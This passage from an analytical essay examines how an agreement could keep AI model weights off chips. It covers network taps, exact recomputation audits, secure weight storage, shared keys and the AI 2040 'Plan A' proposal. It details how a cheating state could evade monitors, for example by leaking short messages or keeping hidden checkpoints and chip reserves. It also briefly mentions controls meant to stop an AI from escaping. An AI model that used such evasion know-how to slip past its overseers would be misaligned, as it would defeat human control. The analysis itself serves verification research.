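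Outgoing traffic therefore needs recomputation as well as a limit. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if the verifier accepted approximate matches, a fully used cluster could in the worst case leak tens of megabits a second, enough to move a 1 TB model in a few days. Exact recomputation would prevent most of that leakage. Neither recomputation nor a limit can stop a very short message from getting out. This is a minor problem for weights, which are huge, but a more serious one if a hidden model is already inside and its owner needs only a brief answer from it.

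### Letting approved models in

A strict limit would also delay the prover's own updates, so approved files need a faster route, like the approved store that would refill diskless racks after a wipe.

Cankaya's overview lists sample rules that would require developers to commit to the weights of every model they train, including intermediate versions, and to get each model approved before using it, even internally. Neither of the two designs specifies how an approved file would get past a strict limit on incoming traffic, but their parts could be combined into a kind of airlock.

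A storage server would stand between the outside world and the AI chips, with a fast link on each side and only one link open at a time. An update file would arrive while the inner link was closed. The inner link would open only if both sides' processors confirmed that the file's hash matched an approved one. Otherwise the server would erase the file.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hashing circuits on a programmable chip costing about $4,000 can process 410 gigabits a second, enough to check a 1 TB file in about 20 seconds. Most of the delay would come from testing and approving each new version of a model. A company that adjusts its models every week would have to wait for approval each time or save up its changes.

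Updates may also have to travel between data centres. One commenter on the overview suggested requiring that every hash leaving one monitored site match a hash entering another. This would show that a file had arrived unchanged, but it would not rule out copying on the way.

An airlock can't control weights that are produced inside the boundary. If the prover is allowed to train on the machines there, it can make a forbidden model without bringing anything in. The agreement would have to ban training on those machines or require verification of the training too.

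### False alarms, frozen software and secrets

When a check fails, the result doesn't show whether the prover cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the audit software made a mistake. Cankaya's overview calls this the attribution problem. Checks stop deterring cheating if the parties can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement collapses if they treat every malfunction as cheating. The overview proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what false alarms look like, and agreeing on a procedure that reveals more and more data until the cause is clear.

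A commenter objected that a cheat could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms, so that the verifier learned to ignore them. If the detector is too noisy, no procedure can tell violations from false alarms. The objection is strong against the part of the overview in which AI models would read conversations and judge whether somebody was using an approved model for a banned purpose. It is weaker for separation, where the verifier checks whether an approved model produced the answer, because exact recomputation gives a yes-or-no result.

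Excusing even a few failures weakens the result, though. If the verifier dismisses one mismatch in 3,000 checks as a fault, the 95% bound on false records rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%. If equipment faults cause one mismatch in every 1,000 checks, the verifier would see about three mismatches a day without any cheating, and about six if 0.1% of the records were also false. It would take several days to distinguish the two cases.

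The same commenter argued that exact recomputation would force operators to freeze all their software or retest it after every update, which would slow honest work as much as cheating and push serious projects onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that inference is normally repeatable already, and the commenter accepted this. Good evidence supports Cankaya. Earlier software that gave identical results at every batch size ran about 20% slower, but DeepSeek reports very little slowdown from the software it released with its V4 model.

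Training is harder to check by recomputation than the running of a finished model. Cankaya notes that common training software adds some numbers in an unpredictable order, so repeated runs can give different results, although repeatable alternatives exist and leading developers already prefer them. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes checking fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, by recomputing only selected stretches of it. But its auditor sees the model's intermediate states, which a rival government would not allow. Separation can avoid these problems if the monitored chips only run finished models.

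The prover's remaining worry is that the equipment will leak secrets, because a verifier could guess what went into the hashes. If each hash covered a single token, there would be only about 200,000 possibilities, and the verifier could compute all their hashes in advance. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip working for a month could uncover sequences of up to about seven tokens of ordinary text. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or covering 100 packets with each hash.

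The audit room is a greater risk because the verifier's computers handle unencrypted data there. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty, and the overview cites CIVET, a system that measured a warhead's radiation and showed inspectors only whether it had passed. An audit room would work similarly, but a deliberate computer failure can leak one bit of information, so the parties would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. The room might need only three racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

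Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the audit room, because they let the prover convince the verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. In one published system, one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 28 chips could produce 3,000 proofs a day. The overview estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips. But these proofs work with whole numbers and don't yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips, so their results would not match the prover's records exactly.

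### If the prover refuses the equipment

Both designs need equipment inside the prover's building, and people, cameras or sensors to guard it. Cankaya and colleagues state that their whole design depends on the tap being the only way in or out, and they leave it to others to ensure this. Cankaya's overview proposes continuously monitoring who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the wiring of the taps and the area around the building. Sensors would check for suspicious radio signals and sounds, and inspectors would examine randomly chosen optical parts. According to the overview, seals or other tamper-proofing are unlikely to replace guards in the near future.

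No one has yet built the complete tap either. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment, and Deutsche Börse has 60 devices recording its trading traffic in Frankfurt. But when Cankaya and colleagues simulated the header rewriter, it ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical data-centre link. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

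A government that refuses all inspection would therefore have to refuse most of this as well. It could still install its own taps and publish the hashes, which would commit it to one version of its records that a defector or a leaked document might later contradict. It could also let outsiders recompute some of its answers, which would show that the declared model produced them. But outsiders could not know whether the taps covered every cable or whether a rate limit was in force, so the verifier could no longer rely on any minimum loading time. It would have to count chips from outside and test them remotely instead.

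Because the boundary can enclose just a few hundred chips, a state could accept guards and taps in one commercial hall and refuse them at its military sites. The verifier would then have good evidence about the hall but none about the country's other chips, including any the state had never declared.

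## Keeping weights in a few places or under shared keys

A government that refuses taps and guards at its data centres might still accept them at one small building. If that building held every copy of a forbidden model's weights, the verifier would not need to monitor the country's chips, but it would have to account for every copy.

### Guarding the file instead of the chips

Scher and Thiergart reached this idea by asking how states could enforce rules on the use of a model, such as a ban on designing weapons with it. Monitors would have to know about every running copy and apply the rule to it, so they would need either to control nearly all the world's AI chips or to know where all the weights are.

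Scher and Thiergart guess that the technology for controlling chips this widely is two to six years away. They also doubt that it would give strong guarantees, because some chips would escape control. So they think it is more promising to guard the weights at a few monitored sites, secured even against the developer.

Separation makes the task easier in one respect. Nobody has to run a stored model, so the site needs no chips or network connection, and monitors only have to make sure the file stays inside.

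Without visits, most of the scheme fails. The prover can declare its storage sites, and satellites can confirm that the buildings exist, but the drive could be in any of them or in none. Outsiders can't check that cameras cover every door or that exit limits cover every cable. Scher and Thiergart also expect the site's security to need continuous monitoring, which requires people or trusted instruments inside.

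Inspectors can get evidence from employees without visiting a site. Scher and Thiergart propose offering asylum to whistleblowers and interviewing staff on neutral ground, with their safety guaranteed. If a storage site had twenty custodians, inspectors could interview all of them. However, the government would decide whom to call a custodian, and it could put pressure on the people it sent through their families at home.

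### Keeping a state away from its own files

The most detailed public work on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal a model, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of ordinary good practice, which at SL2 already includes gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems.

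| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits the rate of outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights are on a completely isolated network; everyone is supervised; nobody can recover a lost key; eight layers |

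RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. In a dispute between states, that community would be part of the government that the verifier suspects. RAND mostly assumes that attackers are foreign, but it warns that companies will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically.

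*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), describes what the top security level would require in practice. They plan for an attack by about 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their main defence is the weight enclave, a group of machines in one building, cut off from outside networks. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop anyone from sending the weights out even if other defences failed. Larger transfers would have to be made on encrypted drives. Anyone entering without an escort would need the highest internal clearance, and nobody could work there alone.

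These rules would give the verifier little assurance if the prover enforced them itself. A rule that two people must always be present stops one employee from copying the file, but not two employees whose government has ordered them to copy it. Thiergart and colleagues also let the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the building. For the rules to constrain the prover, the verifier would have to supply one of the two people and approve the certificate. That person would be a permanent inspector, which the prover has refused to accept.

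RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable. Limiting access reduces the number of people who could steal the weights, but also the number who could tell the verifier about a secret copy.

### Where leading companies stood in 2026

Leading AI companies were probably well short of SL5 in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force, founded in March 2025, that wants companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft concentrates on construction, hardware and other measures that companies have to plan years ahead. They thank senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, though this doesn't mean either company has adopted the standard.

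Anthropic says its security aims include preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company's 2026 safety policy requires protection against insider threats. The policy also recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders as senior as the chief executive, and it names RAND's SL4. This recommendation doesn't show that Anthropic has reached SL4. But a company's promise to keep weights in storage would be much more credible if its security could stop its own chief executive from copying them.

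In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its new model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, it began to require its strictest safeguards for all work involving the model. It also paused a significant number of jobs until staff had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model had reached that level. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's measures against theft put particular emphasis on encrypting Astra's weights.

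In August 2026 RAND also published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for data centres that would run trained models at SL5. The paper describes them as buildable now with proven technology. This is less of a change from RAND's 2024 conclusion than it seems, because the new design allows only limited connections, fixed software and little physical access. It uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step. A storage site would be simpler, since it doesn't need to answer questions from users.

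### Dividing a key among several holders

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so the parties can guard the key instead of a terabyte of weights and leave the encrypted file on the prover's disks. If the prover also holds the key, though, it can run the model whenever it likes. The prover could place the key in escrow, giving it to a third party that will return it only under agreed conditions. But both sides would then have to trust that third party completely.

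Secret sharing, a method invented by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, avoids this by dividing the key among several holders. Suppose that the key is the number 5, and that any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random multiplier, here 3, and forms the line

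$$f(x) = 5 + 3x.$$

The three holders receive the values of this line at $x = 1$, $2$ and $3$, which are 8, 11 and 14. Two points are enough to fix a line. The first two holders can see that theirs rises by 3 at each step, so at $x = 0$ it must have been 3 lower than 8. In a single formula, they compute

$$2 \times 8 - 11 = 5.$$

The second and third holders get the same result from $3 \times 11 - 2 \times 14 = 5$.

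A single holder learns nothing about the key. The first holder knows that the key plus the multiplier leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. The key could be 5 with a multiplier of 3, or 12 with a multiplier of 13, since 25 also leaves a remainder of 8. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one multiplier, so the holder can't rule any of them out. A real system replaces 17 with a prime number larger than any possible key. To require more than two holders, it replaces the line with a curve that takes more points to determine.

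### Who holds the shares

In an agreement on separation, the obvious holders of the key shares are the prover, the verifier and a neutral country. Under a two-of-three rule, the prover and the neutral country could recover the key without the verifier. If the verifier wants a veto, the rule has to require its share every time. But the verifier could then lock the prover out of its own model forever by losing or destroying that share. A prover that spent billions of dollars on the model may not accept this.

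*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) suggests that a company could prove it is obeying a law or norm by sharing control of a model with an outside party. The outside party would then know how and when the company used the model. With shared keys, the verifier would learn of each use because the prover would have to ask for the verifier's share.

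*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, contains a more concrete proposal. Nine founding countries, led by the United States, would together develop AGI, defined here as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. If technically feasible, they would encrypt the weights and divide them so that two-thirds of the founders would have to act together to decrypt them. A footnote in the newsletter version names Shamir's method as one way to do this.

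With nine founders, any six could open the file and any four could block it. If four countries lost their shares, nobody could ever open it. The arrangement also conflicts with Forethought's voting rules, which require two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including whether to deploy a model. The United States would have 52% of the votes, which gives it a veto. But if every founder held one equal share, six others could recover the key without the United States.

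Forethought wants to stop the United States from seizing the project after it has succeeded, which is a different aim from keeping a model off the chips. Half of the project's data centres would be on American soil. If a model were already running there, its decrypted weights would be in the chips' memory, and the other countries could not take them back by withholding their shares of the key. Forethought therefore also proposes kill switches that every founding member could use to shut down the data centres.

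Separation has the same problem as soon as the holders release a key. They could first require attestation that the receiving machine runs approved software, but a state may be able to forge that evidence. If the prover owns the machine and copies the decrypted weights, the key shares no longer protect them. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that decrypt weights only inside the chip and resist physical attack. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection.

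A joint project would at least make access easier. Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool resources highly verifiable even now, because shared institutions tend to give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. The founders of the joint project Forethought proposes could probably send their own staff to its sites. A country that refuses all inspection would be unlikely to join on those terms.

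### Dividing the model itself

The parties could avoid releasing the weights by never assembling them in one place. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes several ways for parties to share control of a running model. In secure multi-party computation, for example, the model's creator splits every parameter into shares, and the holders compute the model's answer together without revealing their shares to one another. This takes far more computation and communication than running the model normally.

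In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation, in which each party holds a different part of the network. Its security depends on how hard it is for one party to train a replacement for the missing part. They tested this on networks that recognise images and on others that play video games. Training a replacement was harder in the games, where the party doing the retraining had no records of how the original network had played. The difficulty depended less on the number of missing parameters than on their type and position in the network.

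Scher and Thiergart suggest something similar as a speculative way of tracking every running copy. One layer of the model would run in a monitored data centre, and the rest could run anywhere. Every copy would have to send its intermediate results to the monitored layer and wait for its output. But the prover would see all of the layer's inputs and outputs, which are ideal data for training a substitute. Martic and colleagues offer a way to measure how much training that would take, but their 2018 results are for small networks and may not apply to today's language models.

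For separation, the breakout time would be the time needed to retrain the missing part. But the prover could skip the retraining if it had kept a copy of the whole model.

### Copies made before the lock

Every form of custody is limited because the developer has the weights in readable form before anyone encrypts them, usually in many versions. A 90-day training run that saves a checkpoint every three hours produces 720 of them, and the last few dozen may be almost as capable as the finished model. The developer could hand over the final version, delete the other 719 checkpoints in front of witnesses and still have a copy of one.

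Visiting the guarded site would reveal nothing about such a copy. RAND includes extra, less secure copies among its 38 routes to theft and notes that they can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. A company protecting its model has a strong reason to find and delete these copies, but a state planning to cheat would keep them hidden.

The verifier may not know what is in storage, since an encrypted file looks like random data. Nuclear inspectors would have a similar problem with dummy warheads. If the model had served the public, auditors could decrypt the stored file in a trusted room and compare the model's answers with those it gave earlier. If the company had always withheld the model, there might be no earlier answers to use for comparison.

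Custody can still delay a prover that had no plan to cheat when it handed over the weights. Suppose a government deletes every other copy, and five years later its successor decides to run the model. The successor would have to obtain the verifier's share of the key or train a replacement. A data centre the size of Colossus 2 could repeat a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in under a month, although gathering the data and the later stages of training would take more time.

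The state would probably still know how to train a similar model. A later RAND report explains that the techniques behind AI progress are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, so they are much harder to contain than weights. If the parties let people use the model at a guarded site, the prover could also use its answers to help train an imitation, a method known as distillation.

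### Starting custody during training

Custody has to begin before the model is worth copying if it is to cover the checkpoints. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking, in which each chip would have a secure processor that controls what enters and leaves the chip. The processor would encrypt any part of the weights on the way out, so every checkpoint on disk would be unreadable from the first step of training. An outside body, or several parties acting together, would hold the keys needed to release the model.

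Model locking as described would not keep the weights off the prover's chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that the developer could still run the model internally, because researchers need to test it during training. Separation would also require the chips to erase their own copies of the key when training ended, leaving only the divided copy, and the verifier would have to trust that they had.

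Locking also requires a lot of access. Chipmakers would have to build the secure processors, and auditors would have to visit training sites to confirm that important projects used them. If the prover refused those visits, the verifier would have only the chips' signed reports and could not tell whether the prover was training another copy on unlocked chips elsewhere. Watching for public releases would expose a leaked model, but not one a government was running in secret.

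Recording every checkpoint takes less new hardware. The prover would publish a hash of each checkpoint as soon as the software saved it, which would commit the prover to one history of the run without revealing any weights. Auditors could later test the record by recomputing the training between two neighbouring checkpoints, if the prover let them do so in a guarded room.

With such a record, the verifier could confirm that the file in storage was the final product of the declared run. If a defector later brought out a drive, the verifier could also use the hashes to check whether it held a checkpoint from that run, if nobody had altered the file. But publishing a hash doesn't stop anyone from copying the checkpoint, so the verifier would also need guards and exit limits at the training site for the whole 90 days.

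## The Plan A proposal and the reserves it would leave

Counting chips, recording traffic and guarding files each help verify one part of a promise to keep weights away from hardware. The most detailed public plan for combining these methods comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China make an agreement, called Plan A, to slow AI development. Timewell (2026) reports that the scenario appeared on 9 July 2026 and that the group was still correcting its supplements on 23 September.

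Plan A is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that its individual authors give it only a 3–15% chance of happening. It mainly aims to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. It would also partly separate finished models from chips, though that is not a goal in itself. Monitored data centres could run only approved models, so every other model would have to stay off nearly all of the world's AI chips.

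### How the agreement would work

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but is not listed as a co-author, summarises the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would first take joint control of new chips. Factories could ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that they complied. The governments would then look for existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC should lead to the rest. Finally, both countries would move their chips to licensed data centres, which the plan calls whitesites, and each would send auditors to the other's sites.

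Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would keep training and selling models at these sites. A ceiling would limit the models' capabilities, and both countries would raise it at the same time.

The monitoring equipment includes the network taps, data-rate limits and memory wipes described in earlier sections. The plan would also remove the back-end network, the fast cables that racks use to exchange results during training. Removing these cables alone would probably not slow training much, because the racks could exchange results over their remaining network. Adding a strict data-rate limit on that network could slow training a great deal. But removing the cables does little to keep the weights apart from hardware that could run them, because one modern rack has enough memory to run the 1 TB model on its own.

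To control what the racks run, the two sides would agree on a list of permitted models and software for running them. The verifier's computers would rerun samples of the recorded work with a listed model and check that the answers matched. After a wipe, the racks would reload quickly from a store of listed weights.

Each state would see much of what the other was doing. Companies would have to publish their research, and the Consortium, which runs the agreement, would decide which new methods were too dangerous to use. In the default design, only the verifier needs to trust the computers that rerun the samples. This design is simpler than Cankaya's audit room, which has three sets of computers, but it protects the prover's secrets less.

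*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the taps would give governments physical access to almost everything that people ask AI systems. The plan lets some services delete users' questions instead of storing them, but the strictest version of this privacy covers only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Even that small exemption affects separation, because a deleted question cannot be rerun. Unless the checks happened immediately, the exempt hardware would have room for 6,250 unchecked copies of the 1 TB model.

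One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work reasonably well with much more private use and without its ban on publishing the weights of advanced models. That may be true for slowing development, but the ban matters much more for keeping weights apart from hardware, because anyone with a hidden server can run a model once its weights are published.

Alexander says the equipment would take one to two years to get ready, but the evidence from the people building it is less encouraging. *Fides*, an open-source test version of the network tap, cites a progress report in which Amodo Design divided the engineering into 17 areas of work and rated six as not started and seven as not on track. A lot of money and political attention would speed this up, but two years looks optimistic for equipment that has to withstand a hostile state.

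### What the missing chips could run

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving a hidden reserve of 1.5%. The low end of the group's 80% interval for the untracked share is reportedly 0.1%, which is an optimistic case.

The 1.5% figure depends on how much access investigators have. Koopmanschap and Barten, who worked mostly from public information, expected further research to leave about 5% of chips unaccounted for. Two governments with full sales records and auditors in the factories would plausibly do better.

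The 1.5% is also a share of a fast-growing total. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about 3% of the world's stock at the time. The scenario assumes a stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The same smuggled chips would be only 0.3% of that stock, but 1.5% of it would be 3 million H100-equivalents, more than four times Epoch's estimate.

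Alexander gives the share as 98.5% of all existing chips in one place and 98.5% of China's chips in another. The difference matters because China would have only about 8% of the world's computing capacity before the agreement, or 16 million H100-equivalents. If China held all of the missing 1.5% of the world's chips, it would be hiding almost a fifth of its own. The table uses the earlier figure of sixteen chips for each copy of the 1 TB model, and the same caution applies, since H100-equivalents measure speed and not memory.

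| Hidden reserve in 2029 | H100-equivalents | Copies of the 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the world's capacity | 200,000 | 12,500 |
| 1.5% of China's capacity | 240,000 | 15,000 |
| Secret project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | about 31,000 |
| 1.5% of the world's capacity | 3 million | about 188,000 |

Models may well be larger by then. The secret project could hold only about 3,900 copies of a 10 TB model.

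The AI Futures Project considered what a hidden fleet could do, and one of its examples is a Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam. A fleet of 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw roughly 220 MW if its chips were as efficient as those Epoch expects at a Google site by late 2028. A dam is a sensible site to consider because it offers power that never touches the public grid and plenty of cold water.

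Alexander reports that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own successors faster and faster. The main reason is a lack of chips. In the branch where the secret project has 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, its legal competitors use about 100 million for AI research, about 200 times as many.

That decade is an estimate for developing new AI. Running an existing model needs none of this research, and a hidden fleet with a copy of the weights could start within hours. A government that wants a forbidden model to find weaknesses in a rival's computer systems may need far fewer than 31,000 copies.

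The verifier should assume that hidden copies exist of any model trained before the agreement. Later models would be harder to smuggle out, because the plan keeps outgoing data so slow that sending the weights over the network would take decades, and guards search people for drives. The AI Futures Project included these measures to stop an AI from escaping, but they would also hinder a thief. They would hinder a government much less if its own guards did the searching.

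The rising ceiling would make some hidden copies less valuable. A model that was too capable to run in 2030 might be below the ceiling a few years later, when anyone could legally use something as good. The copies that matter are therefore those of models well above the ceiling at the time.

A more efficient algorithm would have the opposite effect. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked how the agreement could remain stable if researchers found a way to run superintelligent AI on very little hardware and only the two governments knew of it, since each could then secretly run many copies. If a copy needed one chip instead of sixteen, the same 500,000 chips could hold 500,000 copies.

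### The declared chips

The hidden fleet is not the largest reserve that Plan A would leave. Development of better software would pause in about 2030, but chip factories would keep working. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, which sets out an objection by Tom Davidson, quotes the scenario's growth rates. Computing capacity grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Over three years that comes to

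$$10^{0.7 \times 3} \approx 126,$$

or roughly a hundredfold. Growth then slows to between 0.1 and 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, which Forethought rounds to another hundredfold by 2040.

Davidson compares these chips to dry tinder stacked inside a city while a fire burns at the gates. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as many chips would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times faster. An explosion that would take a year with the chips of 2030 would take about two weeks with those of 2033 and less than a day with those of 2040. The factor of five is a guess about a process nobody has observed, so the exact times are very uncertain, but more chips would almost certainly speed up the explosion.

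For a stored model the effect is simpler, since a hundred times as many chips can hold a hundred times as many copies.

This reserve is convertible, and both governments know where its chips are and allow them to run, so a cheat has to hide only a file of model weights. Every chip that auditors find and move to a monitored site enlarges the reserve. At the start, declared chips outnumber hidden ones by about 66 to 1. If the hidden fleet stays the same size, the ratio rises to about 6,600 to 1 by 2033 and 660,000 to 1 by 2040.

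The checks at monitored sites would have to become stricter as the fleet grew and the hidden share of it shrank. Ruling out misuse of the declared chips on a scale far smaller than the hidden fleet would achieve little, because a cheat could use the hidden chips anyway. With 1.5% of chips hidden, about 200 clean random checks would limit false records to the same share, by the formula used earlier for recomputation. By 2033 the hidden chips would be 0.015% of the total, and matching that share would take about 20,000 clean checks. By 2040 it would take 2 million. A growing fleet could support that many checks, but equipment that raised one false alarm per thousand checks might be tolerable at first and useless by 2040, when it would raise about 2,000 false alarms.

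A cheat could also use the two reserves together. Hidden chips could produce a small file of changes to an approved model, and a link with enough bandwidth for customers' videos could carry that file into the monitored racks within seconds. The larger, monitored fleet could then run copies of the changed model.

Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, about 18 of those 48 percentage points would fall in the first three years. The remaining breakdowns, nearly two-thirds of the total, would come when the declared fleet was already about a hundred times larger than at the start.

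### Why the plan lets the fleet grow

Plan A favors more hardware over better software for several reasons. With plenty of chips, developers can make models more capable by making them larger, and can leave the models' reasoning in text that people can read. A secret project could also obtain new algorithms through leaks much more easily than it could obtain a million chips. As the declared fleet grows, a fixed number of hidden chips gives its owner less of an advantage.

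Davidson accepts that these are real benefits, but leans towards starting with the opposite approach, in which governments would stop building chips and factories while developers slowly improved their software. If that turned out badly, governments could build more chips later, whereas nobody will want to demolish data centres that already exist. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement also preferred tight limits on chip supply, and thought these limits alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

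If the only goal is separation, Davidson's order seems better. Someone with a finished model needs chips but no new software, so a smaller declared fleet reduces what a breach could achieve. The drawback is that hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total.

Davidson also suggests designing advanced software and chips for each other, so that the software runs very inefficiently on the hardware of secret projects. Applying this to stored weights would separate them from undeclared chips without any custody. A state could rewrite the software for its own chips, but that would take time and skilled people, and the state might still get far fewer useful copies.

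### Threatening to destroy the data centres

Davidson raised the dry-tinder objection in comments on a draft, so the AI Futures Project had an answer before he published it. Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the answer is partly in the supplementary material and partly in the idea of mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would build almost all of its data centres within the other's reach, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China detected a violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China's.

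In the terms used for breakout time, this makes the response very fast but doesn't help with detection, which Davidson lists as his first concern. If an intelligence explosion takes less than a week, a verifier that needs several days to notice will be too late. The cheat could also send the weights and research out of the buildings just before the bombs arrived, so that both survived the loss of the chips and gave it a head start on rebuilding.

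Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could join the race and keep its own, which by the 2030s would run much of its economy. China would also need to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly build replacements. The plan depends on China being willing to punish cheating, but the fear of retaliation that prevents attacks in a nuclear standoff would also stop China from doing so.

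He suggests fixing this by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without asking a human. This seems far too dangerous, given how often the monitoring equipment might raise false alarms, unless the systems waited for much stronger evidence than a failed check. But waiting would use up the time automation was meant to save.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to learn while they work. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they compromise. The author who replied said that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that openness and the threat of destruction would still improve on the present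 situation.

The critic answered that nuclear deterrence also relies on radar stations that can detect a launch. No instrument gives an equally clear sign of a dangerous AI project. People would have to decide whether a missing shipment of chips was a clerical error or the start of a secret data centre. The plan's own list of possible failures includes cases where the monitoring works but officials explain the warning away.

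Such doubt would grow if inspectors had less access. It also gives governments another reason to refuse inspections, because a country that lets a rival's auditors map its data centres helps that rival choose targets.

### Plan A without visits

If both countries accepted the rest of Plan A but let no foreign auditors into their factories or data centres, they would still exchange declarations, publish research and place their buildings where the plan specifies. The table shows what each side could still learn or do.

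| Part of the plan | What remains without visits |
|---|---|
| Large data centres are where their owners say | Survives, because satellites can see them |
| Each side can destroy the other's data centres | Survives, but with much less evidence about when to do it |
| New chips go only to licensed sites | Weakens, especially for chips a country makes itself |
| The governments find 98.5% of existing chips | Weakens, because auditors can't check sales records against actual chips |
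| Chips stop without "continue" messages | Weakens, because nobody can check for tampering |
| Only approved models run at monitored sites | Fails |
| Weights can't enter or leave quickly | Fails |

Supply records would still give a rough upper limit on the size of the hidden fleet. But without auditors in the factories, China would have to rely on records kept by American companies and their suppliers, and the United States on records kept by Huawei and its manufacturers.

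Outside observers would find it much harder to establish what happens at the declared sites. Satellites could show that a data centre was drawing 500 MW, and "continue" messages could show that somebody had requested them, but neither would reveal which model was running. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even totals such as the computing power used to train a model, or the split between training and inference, reveal little about compliance, and outside observers would not reliably have those totals either. Hashes from taps that the owner installed would cover only the traffic the owner chose to record.

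So removing the auditors weakens verification more than raising the hidden share of chips from 1.5% to 5% or even 10%. The auditors give the verifier good evidence about what 98.5% of the chips are running. Without them, the verifier could still count the declared chips but would have almost no evidence about what any chips are running, so the whole declared fleet would become a reserve. That fleet grows a hundredfold in three years. In the full plan, this growth makes the hidden chips unimportant, but without auditors it would enlarge the unmonitored reserve, which would be a reason to reject this version.

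The "continue" messages look more promising, because sending them requires no access to the building. But Davidson points out that a cheating owner might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism. The verifier could withhold the messages for an hour and use satellites to see whether the cooling fans stopped. The owner could pass this test, however, by turning the chips off by hand for the hour, and would still be able to run them without permission.

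Chips in what Davidson calls cold storage would be easier to check. Under Plan A, each country also keeps some chips that the threat of destruction does not cover, divided in the proportions that existed before the agreement (80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else). If these chips are unused, the buildings holding them should give off almost no heat, which satellites can check. A cold building would not prove that the chips were inside, and a few servers could run unnoticed, but running thousands of copies of a model there would be hard to hide. If visits were impossible, the two countries could keep more of their chips switched off and fewer running in buildings closed to inspectors.

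Placing data centres abroad might also help. The host country would control the power lines and network cables outside the fence, so its engineers could measure the electricity and slow the incoming traffic without entering the site. Mongolia, for example, could limit every cable into an American data centre in its territory so that the 1 TB model would take weeks to arrive. The Americans would have to trust Mongolia not to tamper with their traffic, and China would have to trust it not to give in to American pressure. The limit also wouldn't prevent an employee from carrying the weights in on a portable drive, since the guards at the door would be American.
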